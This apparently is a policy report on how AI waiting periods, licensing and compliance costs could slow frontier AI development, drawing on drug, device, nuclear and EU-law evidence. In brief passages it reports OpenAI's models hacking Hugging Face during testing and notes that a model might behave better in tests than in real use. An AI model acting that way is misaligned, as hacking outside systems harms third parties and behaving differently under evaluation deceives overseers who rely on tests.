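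Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that faster coding can leave other work as the bottleneck. Researchers still have to choose good ideas and wait for experiments to finish. If half of a project is coding and that half becomes eight times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.78 times as fast.

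A waiting period may nevertheless hold back more progress as AI speeds up AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic then estimated at least 1.5 when it released Opus 5.5 in September. It later raised its estimate to 1.7, and METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9. Part of the last increase came from adding unreleased models to the data, so these figures don't measure growth alone.

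Company reports may also lead lawmakers to underestimate how much AI speeds up research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

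METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. If s, the speedup from each new model, rose from 1.19 to 1.5, a 75-day wait would delay development by about 25 days instead of 12. A waiting period can therefore slow development more each year even if Congress never changes its length.

### What would a law add?

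A law adds less delay for a developer that would have waited anyway. Anthropic already waits 14 days, so a 75-day requirement would add 61 days. The company would lose about 12 days of development at s = 1.25 and 30.5 days at s = 2. A competitor with no waiting period of its own would lose 15 or 37.5 days. The law would slow both companies but remove the disadvantage of 2.8 to 7 days per model that Anthropic now accepts voluntarily.

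Companies may not keep waiting voluntarily when competition is strong. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after a Google employee said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, but supporting coordinated limits doesn't oblige a company to slow down alone. After the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, Bloomberg's analysts argued that repeated delays cost more when customers can buy a comparable model elsewhere, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】彭博經濟研究：OpenAI推遲模型發布，凸顯人工智能安全競爭成本* (2026).

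Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes voluntary speed limits. A developer would commit not to advance faster than it could do safely, unless keeping the promise would let a demonstrably less cautious competitor pull ahead. The exception is understandable, but it could release every developer from its commitment as soon as one refused to take part. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might slow down together with other labs but that some of them might not agree, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’*. If a law covered every US developer, none could cite a less cautious American competitor as a reason to stop waiting.

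Companies also can't easily tell whether their rivals are waiting. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI had paused some training while Anthropic saw no need to pause. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its training for several weeks. In November, OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc pauses.

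A waiting period would be harder to verify than a release rule. Anyone can see when a product goes on sale, but an inspector would need internal records to see which model helped design an experiment. The exemption for safety work would also be hard to police, since a tool that finds errors in a training run could make the next model both safer and more capable. Amodei also wants evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies, who could check for violations. He has written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large tech companies "as a complete solution" (quoted by the blogger thezvi).

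How much time a developer loses would also depend on whether the rule sets a fixed wait or a safety condition. OpenAI proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass successive capability thresholds, and wants the first test to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Under such a condition, a company that was ready early might lose no time, while one that couldn't meet the standard might have to stop indefinitely. Amodei's plan combines a fixed wait with a safety condition, because it would also block training or deployment above certain thresholds if safety had not kept up.

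An agency's power to extend the fixed wait creates similar uncertainty. At s = 2, extending the wait from 75 days to 180 would raise the development delay from 37.5 days to 90. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei says little about how to keep the officials with this power in check. A statutory limit on extensions would answer part of that objection, but it could force officials to let a company proceed with a dangerous model before they understood it.

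A US waiting period would not bind Chinese developers. Losing 37.5 days would erase about a fifth of the roughly six-month US lead, and each new model would bring further losses. A waiting period also wouldn't hold back distillation the way a release delay might, because the model could already be on sale. Amodei proposes protecting the lead by other means, mainly tighter controls on China's access to advanced chips.

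## What do drug, device and nuclear licensing show about delay?

China's approval system is three years old and the United States has no licensing law for AI, so the best long-run evidence on licensing comes from other industries. Supporters of AI licensing often cite these industries as models. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, called for a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as Shibu (2026) reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*. He said convincing the FDA that a drug is safe takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, according to IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). Amodei would rather copy the Federal Aviation Administration, according to Turan's *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (2026).

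Studies of drugs, medical devices and nuclear reactors show that approval can add months or years, and that looser rules can lead to many more new products. Understaffed regulators, unclear standards and changing requirements cause much of the avoidable delay. These problems could affect AI too, but the delays in other industries are a poor guide to how long AI developers would wait.

### Drug reviews before and after 1992

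By 1992 the FDA had too few staff to keep up with new drug applications. That year Congress passed a law requiring drug companies to pay fees towards the cost of reviews, and the FDA agreed to targets for how quickly it would finish them.

Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added to its staff. The amount of money for staff seemed to matter much more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers. But staff numbers grew while the new targets were taking effect, so the targets may explain some of the improvement.

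Olson, of Yale University, estimated that reviews became 50% faster overall after the law, which would shorten a 24-month review to 16 months. Olson also describes an older cause of delay that extra staff can't remove. Officials reviewed drugs very cautiously because they were afraid of approving one that later harmed people. An AI regulator would have the same incentive to be cautious, since the public would blame it for a disaster but might hardly notice a month's delay to a better model.

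Faster reviews may have led the FDA to approve riskier drugs. A New England Journal of Medicine study, described in Insurance Journal's *Riskier Drugs Tied to Faster U.S. Approval, Industry Financing* (2008), found that drugs approved close to a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later or to need the FDA's most serious safety warning. Some of these drugs may have been harder to assess. Another possible explanation, from the consumer group Public Citizen's newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, is that officials could leave safety questions for studies after approval. Companies often don't finish those studies. Research cited in Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do such studies five years after the drugs were approved in 2008.

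In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar combination of industry money and a time limit. AI companies would fund a standards body that reviewed their models for up to 30 days before release, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The money could pay for more reviewers, but Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most people able to evaluate frontier models already work for the developers. The plan would also need to settle what happens if the reviewers haven't finished by day 30. Allowing release at that point would limit the delay but could let a dangerous model through, while requiring the developer to keep waiting would make the 30 days only a target.

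### The penalty for going first

Medical devices show how unclear standards can slow the first company to build something new. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2016) uses about 30 years of US data to compare the first high-risk device of each kind with later ones. The first spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process, which implies a wait of about 28 months, compared with 21 for later devices. Stern estimates that this delay accounts for at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

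Uncertainty about what the regulator wants explains the delay better than the time regulators need to understand new technology. Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel a device was technically. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* explains that the first company applies without specific guidance, and the regulator can then use what it learns to write guidance for later applicants. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that Stern recommends publishing such guidance promptly.

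Smaller companies were also less likely to be pioneers, possibly because they had less money to absorb the penalty for going first. But they may have had other reasons, such as the cost of clinical trials.

Drugs show the opposite pattern, and regulators approve early entrants faster than later ones. Stern, quoted in FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, attributes this to drugs being fairly similar to one another and to regulators having decades of experience with them. In a discussion on IGERT Video Hall, a site for research presentations, Stern added that the approval process therefore gives a pioneering drug more time without competitors but gives a pioneering device less.

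Frontier AI looks more like devices, because models change quickly and regulators are new to them. The US government's actions in 2026 also fit the pattern. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were among the first models to reach a worrying level of cyberattack skill, and the public lost access to them for 19 and 13 days, respectively. GPT-6 Astra was later and more capable, but its review caused no known delay. Three models are too few to establish a penalty, and Fable 5 was already on sale when the government acted.

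Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter post by a former White House staff member, said in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model cleared. It predicted that officials would refuse every request until they had a safety standard, which proved too pessimistic when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July.

A pioneer penalty would be especially harmful in a race because the leading company would wait longer for approval than its followers. If a follower waits 30 days and the leader waits 34% longer, or about 40 days, the leader's head start on release shrinks by about 10 days, even though both companies obey the same law. Clear published standards could reduce that loss without weakening the tests.

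### When the FDA relaxed its rules for devices

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA moved types of medical device into a less strictly regulated class. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence and full approval. Most Class II devices only have to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and most Class I devices need little more than registration of the factory. Rogers cites an earlier survey of 204 mostly young firms, in which companies put the average cost of getting through the FDA's process at $75 million for Class III devices and $24 million for Class II.

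Rogers compared each reclassified type with similar types that stayed in their class, before and after the change. This removes the effect of trends common to both groups, such as general medical progress. The method works only if the two groups would have developed alike without the change, and Rogers found no sign that they were diverging before it.

When devices moved from Class III to Class II, patent filings and new product submissions rose by 140% to 315%, depending on the measure and comparison group. Entry by new firms rose from about one firm every ten years to seven, an increase of 600%. The least experienced firms increased their submissions the most. These results come from only 12 reclassifications.

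Submissions jumped as soon as the rules changed, but patents rose gradually over several years. Rogers suggests that firms already had some products that they were selling in Europe or hadn't thought worth taking through the stricter process. The old rules had mainly delayed the release of those products. The slow rise in patents suggests that the rules had also delayed development by discouraging research.

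The effects on safety were mixed. Serious incidents did not rise consistently after the move from Class III to Class II, but Rogers' preferred comparison suggested an increase in hospitalizations. After the move from Class II to Class I, hospitalizations fell by 61% to 71%. Rogers attributes this improvement mainly to lawsuits, which companies could no longer defend against by citing their compliance with FDA rules. The improvement was weaker among small firms, which can escape large damages through bankruptcy.

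This evidence doesn't support starting AI with light rules. Rogers estimates that moving a device from Class III to Class II makes it less safe until that type of device is about 30 years old. For the move to Class I, it takes 63 years. By then, companies and regulators know how the products fail. The study covers improvements to established devices, and Rogers describes review before sale as a compelling approach for high-risk, groundbreaking products. Frontier models are much closer to that description. The results also measure the combined effect of less testing, lower costs and shorter waits, so they don't show what a 30-day delay alone would do.

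### Reactors that changed during construction

A licence doesn't end regulatory delay if officials can change the requirements afterwards. The best-known example is US nuclear power, which the Congressional Budget Office examined in *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich, 1979). Utilities needed a permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to start building a reactor and a licence to operate it. The average construction permit review lengthened from 10 months in 1967 to 39 months in 1977, partly because of officials' workload. The NRC's predecessor was already reporting a growing licensing burden in 1971, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3*.

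Only 30% to 35% of a reactor's design was complete when the NRC reviewed it for a construction permit. The utility designed the rest during construction and needed approval as it went. Safety standards also changed during construction. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant, for instance, the NRC wrote new fire rules that cost about $1 million per reactor to implement. Ehrlich estimated that each month of delay during construction cost $10.6 million, so a rule change that held up the whole project could cost far more in lost time than in equipment.

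Ehrlich then compared the completion dates that utilities had announced for 84 reactors with their latest schedules. On average they were 26 months late.

| Source of construction delay | Average months per reactor |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | 7.1 |
| Trouble raising money | 5.0 |
| Government, including courts and referendums | 4.9 |
| Problems managing the project | 4.7 |
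| Labour and materials | 2.0 |
| Unknown | 2.3 |

The NRC's actions, including design changes during construction, accounted for no more than about two of the 26 months. Regulation added more delay before construction began. In a separate sample of 24 projects, permits came an average of 10 months later than the NRC's 21-month target, and unresolved safety and environmental questions accounted for about six of those months.

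These figures show that requirements can cause delay after a permit is issued, but they don't support blaming regulators for most of it. The figures are limited because the reactors were on average only 27% complete, with more delays to come, and the report appeared in the same month as the Three Mile Island accident, which led to stricter rules. One cause of delay could also make another harder to see. Money problems postponed the Catawba plant, but the NRC's review of its emergency cooling system would have delayed it anyway.

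Something similar could happen in AI if a rule changed during training. Suppose a developer is 60 days into a 90-day pretraining run when a regulator bans part of the training data. If the developer has to start again, it loses 60 days even if there is no review. A new rule about filters, which the developer can add after training, might add only a few days.

Earlier decisions could prevent some of this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers submit a risk assessment before a large training run, and suggests that regulators might eventually have to approve the run. Ehrlich's report makes no recommendations, but it describes standard designs and early approval of reactor sites as potentially the two most effective reforms. Early site approval would help partly by moving some of the review to a time when delay costs far less. Ehrlich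 estimated that standard designs could cut the safety review by 12 to 18 months, but only if the government stopped demanding changes to reactors it had already approved, which would have meant treating reactors as a mature technology. An AI regulator could hardly promise to stop demanding changes while each new generation of models brings new abilities.

### Carpenter and Ezell on an "FDA for AI"

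Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote the study of drug review times, later examined with Carson Ezell whether the FDA's approach could work for frontier AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. They argue that such regulation depends on several conditions, which frontier AI meets poorly.

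| What approval assumes | How drugs meet the condition | The difficulty with frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A defined product | A drug is one registered molecule | Further training or added tools can change a model's risks after approval |
| Measurable risk | Doctors know the common harms and have data on thousands of patients | Some of the feared harms have never happened |
| Observable testing | The FDA knows which trials are under way and sees the results | Developers don't record or share all their tests |
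| Observable development | Unapproved drugs are hard to sell through doctors and insurers | Other companies can modify a model without the regulator seeing it |

The first condition also causes problems for Amodei's preferred regulatory model. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft design and then a factory to build copies of it, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains. Those copies are meant to be identical, but AI developers revise their models every few weeks or months, so a regulator would have to decide which revisions need a new review. Reviewing every revision would multiply the delays, and reviewing only a few might leave a dangerous one untested.

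Measuring risk is probably the hardest condition to meet. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) found that no major jurisdiction had set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, whereas aviation has a standard of one in a billion. If a regulator chose one failure in 10,000 attempts, a developer would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its model met the standard. Software could run that many tests quickly, but the result would apply only to situations like those in the test. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in tests than in real use.

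Carpenter and Ezell raise another difference that matters more for the speed of development. An unapproved drug in a laboratory is unlikely to hurt the public, but someone could steal an unreleased AI model. A model can also cause harm during testing, as happened in July when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Approval before release would come too late to prevent either. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for some earlier steps, such as a large training run. A regulator that required this would control development itself, and a slow decision could delay work on the next model as well as its launch.

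They don't consider these problems insoluble, and some conditions are easier to meet than others. Only a few companies build frontier models, and their largest training runs use so much computing power that data-centre operators could report them. The SAFE draft's plan to put government evaluators inside AI companies would make testing easier to observe, but it wouldn't give the evaluators a way to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

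### Trials that take years and tests that take weeks

According to Carpenter and Ezell, the main burden of approval comes from the experiments a company must run, not from the agency's decision. In medicine those experiments are slow because researchers must wait to see what happens to patients. In *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices*, Rising and Moscovitch (2015) found that the main trials for 27 innovative devices lasted a median of three years, ranging from three months to about seven years.

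METR spent two weeks testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The EU Code suggests about four weeks for most evaluations, and three years is 39 times as long. Hinton's billion-dollar figure doesn't apply to AI either, since ten times Wilson's estimate for a good set of evaluations would be only $2.35 million. An AI regulator could have the FDA's power to refuse approval without taking as long to decide. Approval would take much longer if the regulator wanted evidence about slow effects on people, such as whether months of using a model harmed their mental health.

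But a short delay can be expensive when products are soon out of date. Device patents run from the filing date, so a longer approval process also leaves companies less time to sell a device without imitators. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a 2026 economic model in which three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices raised companies' development effort for the EU market by about 13%. That figure comes from the model's assumptions, not from observed company behavior.

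For an AI developer, a rival's next launch matters more than a patent's expiry. The pioneering device makers in Stern's study waited about 28 months, or 12% of a 20-year patent. The AI model in the earlier example would lead the market for only 48 days, so a 30-day delay would use up more than 60% of its lead. By this measure, AI developers could lose more from a one-month wait than device makers do from a wait of over two years. The loss would be mainly in sales, not in research.

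### Benefits that waiting times don't measure

Stern's study and Rising and Moscovitch's measure how long approved devices took to reach patients, so they leave out any patients the FDA protected by keeping a dangerous device off the market. Requiring approval can also make products safer before a company applies. Carpenter and Ezell argue that companies test more when a regulator's standard is higher than their own. A company that expects to submit more products has a reason to behave well, because a good reputation may bring faster approval.

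*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* offers a way to include these benefits. Each month of review deprives patients of drugs that do more good than harm, but also protects them from drugs that do more harm than good. An average waiting time combines both effects, and officials usually don't know which kind of drug they are reviewing until they finish.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a new model would bring its users $10 million a day more in benefits than existing models do. Delaying its release by 30 days for a review would cost them $300 million. If the danger is an incident causing $1 billion in damage, the threshold for a catastrophe in California's law, the review would have to reduce the probability of that incident by 30 percentage points to be worthwhile. For a $100 billion incident, 0.3 points would be enough. Drug regulators can often estimate such probabilities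 from clinical trials, but an AI regulator would have to decide without a reliable estimate whether a month's delay was justified.

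## Do the costs fall harder on small developers?

A rule that costs every developer the same amount takes a larger share of a small developer's income. The US frontier laws avoid most of this problem by exempting small developers, and probably only five to ten companies have to meet their main requirements. Broad laws without such exemptions are a greater risk to small firms. After the EU's data protection law took effect, websites dropped small suppliers more often than large ones, and European start-ups raised less money than American ones. The two EU figures that critics quote most often, 17% and €400,000, come from estimates for high-risk AI applications and are weak evidence about the cost of training frontier models.

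### Fixed and variable costs

A fixed cost stays the same however much a company sells. Writing a safety framework is mostly a fixed cost, because a company needs only one. Variable costs rise with activity. Testing is the main example, since each new model needs its own tests.

Suppose a frontier law costs every developer a fixed $5 million a year, a deliberately high figure that is about twice the price of the large test campaign described earlier. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that pace.

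| Yearly revenue | Share taken by a $5 million cost | Do SB 53's main duties apply above 10^26 operations? |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | No |
| $500 million | 1% | Only above this line |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | Yes |
| $68 billion | 0.007% | Yes |

The cost is 136 times as heavy a burden for a company at the $500 million threshold as for Anthropic. Without the threshold, the burden on the $50 million company would be even heavier.

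Variable costs only partly narrow the gap between large and small developers, because they depend on the number of models and not on revenue. If the fixed cost is $2 million a year and each release adds $500,000, a developer with six releases a year pays $5 million, or about $830,000 per model, while a developer with one release pays $2.5 million.

Compliance also takes up a larger share of staff time at small developers. Rinehart (2025) argues in *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill* that established companies can spread compliance costs over large revenues, while start-ups pay with money meant for products and hiring. The article also reports chatbots' estimates of the work that an early version of New York's RAISE Act would create. The highest is 2,810 hours in the first year, which is nearly 3% of the working time of a 50-person lab and 0.03% of a 5,000-person company's.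 These estimates are as weak as the chatbot figures discussed earlier, but the small lab's share would be a hundred times larger at any number of hours. In a small lab, the person who understands the model well enough to write its risk assessment may also be the person training the next one, so the work is more likely to delay development.

A delayed release can cost a small developer more than the paperwork does. If a review holds up its only product for 30 days, a lab that spends $10 million a month and has $120 million in the bank loses a twelfth of its cash. A large developer can keep selling its older models during the delay.

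### Who the thresholds cover

The main duties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers that meet both the computation test and the revenue test. SB 53 also counts affiliates' revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), so a large company can't avoid these duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

California's legislature raised the revenue threshold from $100 million before passing the bill. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. At the old threshold, the hypothetical $5 million would have been 5% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties.

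Developers that pass only the computation test have lighter duties, such as the basic transparency report and incident reports. According to Gluck's comparison, the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties against large frontier developers, so the smaller ones face less legal risk as well as less work.

Nobody has published an official count of the companies covered. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* says frontier rules need to focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. As a rough check, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its scenarios. If each developer had trained three to six of the 30, there would be five to ten developers. With 80 models, there would be 13 to 27, though not all of them would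 have $500 million in revenue.

New York should provide a better count once the RAISE Act takes effect, because the state must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of what a developer can afford. A lab that has raised billions from investors but has no revenue avoids the main duties in both states. Under the FRONTIER Act, spending on AI development would also count, but the upper tiers have minimum revenues too.

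The computation test gives small firms more reliable protection, because training a frontier model is expensive. The researchers Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in mid-2024. A developer that can pay for such a run can probably also afford $5 million for compliance, which would add about 7% to the cost. Most start-ups can't afford the run, so the price of computation, rather than these laws, keeps them from the frontier.

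### Who could be caught next

That protection weakens as computation gets cheaper. If the price of computation halved every two years, the $70 million run would cost $35 million in mid-2026 and $17.5 million in mid-2028. The same $5 million compliance cost would rise from 7% to 29% of the training bill.

The companies closest to the 10^26 line are those that had already trained fairly large models. Epoch AI's list, which stops around mid-2025, includes 33 models estimated to have used at least 10^25 operations. Twelve developers made them, including Mistral, Inflection, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only xAI and Anthropic had a model with a numerical estimate above 10^26, and the Anthropic estimate was speculative. Mistral Large 2 was estimated at 2.1 × 10^25, about a fifth of the threshold. The largest training runs have grown about 4.6-fold a year, so a developer that kept pace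 would close that gap in about a year. Some of the twelve may therefore have crossed the line since the list ended.

Epoch AI projects a median of 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. The number of companies should grow more slowly than the number of models, because the total is cumulative and the leading developers will account for many of the models. If each developer had ten, the 235 models would come from about two dozen developers.

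Computing operations used for later modifications also count towards the threshold, so a developer whose original training run used 7 × 10^25 operations would exceed it by using another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Small frontier developers that passed the threshold this way would mostly face the lighter duties until their revenue exceeded $500 million.

The thresholds can move in either direction. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that the law's scope could widen as more models passed the threshold, and described the yearly review meant to prevent this. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would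 apply. The department can't change the thresholds itself, so the legislature would have to do so.

The exemption for small firms may not be permanent. The law's findings mention the need to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but they also say that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be necessary.

### Where the EU's 17% and €400,000 come from

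Both figures trace back to research that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, did with two consultancies for the European Commission in 2020. The Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) estimates the yearly cost of meeting five requirements for a hypothetical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. The requirements cover training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. The work takes 343 hours, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Extra data, security testing and a fifth of one employee's time add €18,300. The total of €29,277 is 17.22% of the development cost.

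The 17% assumes that the company does none of this work already. The researchers expected existing practice and growing experience to reduce the cost to €18,629, or 11%, by 2025. They had no company records to base this on, so they assumed that firms could avoid at most half the cost and estimated how well prepared each industry was from how heavily it used data. The 17% could also be too low, because most of the experts at a workshop thought the hourly wage of €32 was too little for AI specialists. Doubling the wage would raise the figure to almost 24%.

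In 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposed law, reworked the study and produced the €400,000 figure. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller estimated that a small business with a €10 million turnover could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product and lose about 40% of its profit. Mueller also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%.

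CEPS, the think tank that had done the original research, objected. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) traced each number to its probable source.

| Claim | Probable source | CEPS's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 17% extra cost on all AI spending | The €29,277 yearly cost of a €170,000 system | Only high-risk systems bear it, and less if the company already follows good practice |
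| €31 billion over five years | 17% of the highest forecast of all AI investment | The study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk |
| Up to €400,000 for a small firm | €330,000 to set up a quality management system, plus €71,400 to maintain it for a year | Setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000, and a firm that already has one avoids much of this |

The cost estimates depend most on the share of AI systems assumed to be covered. Mueller put the cost to European businesses at €10.9 billion a year by 2025. The original study's range for that year was €347 million to €726 million, with 10% of systems covered and existing practice taken into account. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that the think tank's costs were "largely overstated".

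Mueller had a better case on quality management systems, the documented procedures a company uses to control how it designs and checks its products. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff left out the cost of these systems because most companies making AI systems already had them. But according to the Commission's own supporting study, many software-only companies had to certify such systems for the first time under the EU's medical device rules, and the upfront cost could keep small firms out of the market. A bill of several hundred thousand euros was therefore plausible for a young software company without a quality system.

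The European Commission's estimates were much lower. Its *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* gives a one-off compliance cost of €6,000 to €7,000 per application, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) puts compliance at up to 4% to 5% of investment in high-risk AI and verification at another 2% to 5%. In the summary, the Commission accepts that small firms would bear costs similar to those of large firms, but argues against exempting them because a small software company can affect millions of people.

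All of these numbers are forecasts for a draft law, and the high-risk rules still don't apply. The old figures still circulate despite the corrections. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) repeats both the 17% and the €400,000. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* gives newer estimates, also for a high-risk tool, of €320,000 to €600,000 in initial costs for a 50-worker company and up to €150,000 a year afterwards.

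High-risk AI covers specific uses, such as software that grades students or decides school admissions. The Act regulates general-purpose models separately, through the testing and reporting duties described earlier. The study doesn't support applying its 17% to a $1 billion training run, which would give a compliance cost of $170 million, about 70 times the price of the large test campaign. Its example was a €170,000 product, and much of its cost was for staff time that wouldn't grow in proportion to the computing bill.

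### What the EU has done for small firms

The EU has since reduced the burden on smaller companies. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reported that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. The regulation extends several concessions for small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps", which ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) defines as companies with fewer than 750 employees and turnover of up to €150 million.

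Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists four benefits:

- a simplified template for technical documentation, which the bodies that certify products must accept;
- quality management requirements in proportion to the company's size;
- priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under supervision;
- lower caps on penalties.

The change to quality management addresses the cost behind the €400,000 claim. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, the original Act let only microenterprises use the simplified approach, and the reform proposal extended it to all small and medium-sized firms. The penalty caps could matter even more to a company facing a fine. For most breaches, the Act's maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, and the lower figure applies to small firms, so one with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000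 for such a breach.

ACT, a trade association that lobbied for some of these changes, says they address several of its members' concerns. But most of the relief is for makers of high-risk applications. It does little for a small European company that wants to train a model above 10^25 operations, because the company would still have to test the model and report serious incidents.

### What happened to small firms under other rules

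The GDPR is a useful comparison because it has few exemptions for small firms. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares funding for European and American technology start-ups before and after the law took effect in May 2018. The number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average deal shrank by 39.6%, relative to the American start-ups. The study covers only the first months, when investors may have been waiting to see how strictly officials would enforce the law. Some of the money may also have moved to the United States instead of disappearing.

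The GDPR had a larger effect on apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave, after which the number of new apps fell by half. The law affected so much of the store that a clean comparison group is hard to find, and many of the lost apps probably had few users. The fall in new apps is more worrying than the exits, because nobody can tell in advance which new apps would have succeeded.

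The clearest evidence on market concentration comes from the companies that supply websites with advertising, analytics and similar tools. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the suppliers used by more than 27,000 leading websites. One week after GDPR enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration rose by 17%, and the relative shares of Google and Facebook grew. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted longer in advertising.

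A website owner who doubts that a small supplier follows the law can drop it, even if the supplier does comply. Similarly, if business customers came to see a published safety framework or an outside audit as a sign of quality, a small AI developer that the law exempts might have to pay for one anyway to win their business.

American payroll data suggest that compliance can burden medium-sized firms most. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) uses records of the jobs at individual workplaces from 2002 to 2014 to estimate how much of the wage bill paid for compliance work. The average firm spent between 1.3% and 3.3%. The share was highest at workplaces with about 500 employees and lower at smaller and larger ones. Exemptions may protect the smallest firms, while the largest can spread their fixed costs over more output. The estimate excludes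 fees for outside lawyers and consultants, on whom small firms may rely more.

If complying with SB 53 cost $5 million a year, the cost as a share of revenue would again rise and then fall with company size. A frontier developer with $499 million in revenue would pay almost none of it, one just above $500 million would pay 1% of its revenue, and the share would shrink as revenue grew further. A fast-growing company could go from the lightest burden to the heaviest in a single year.

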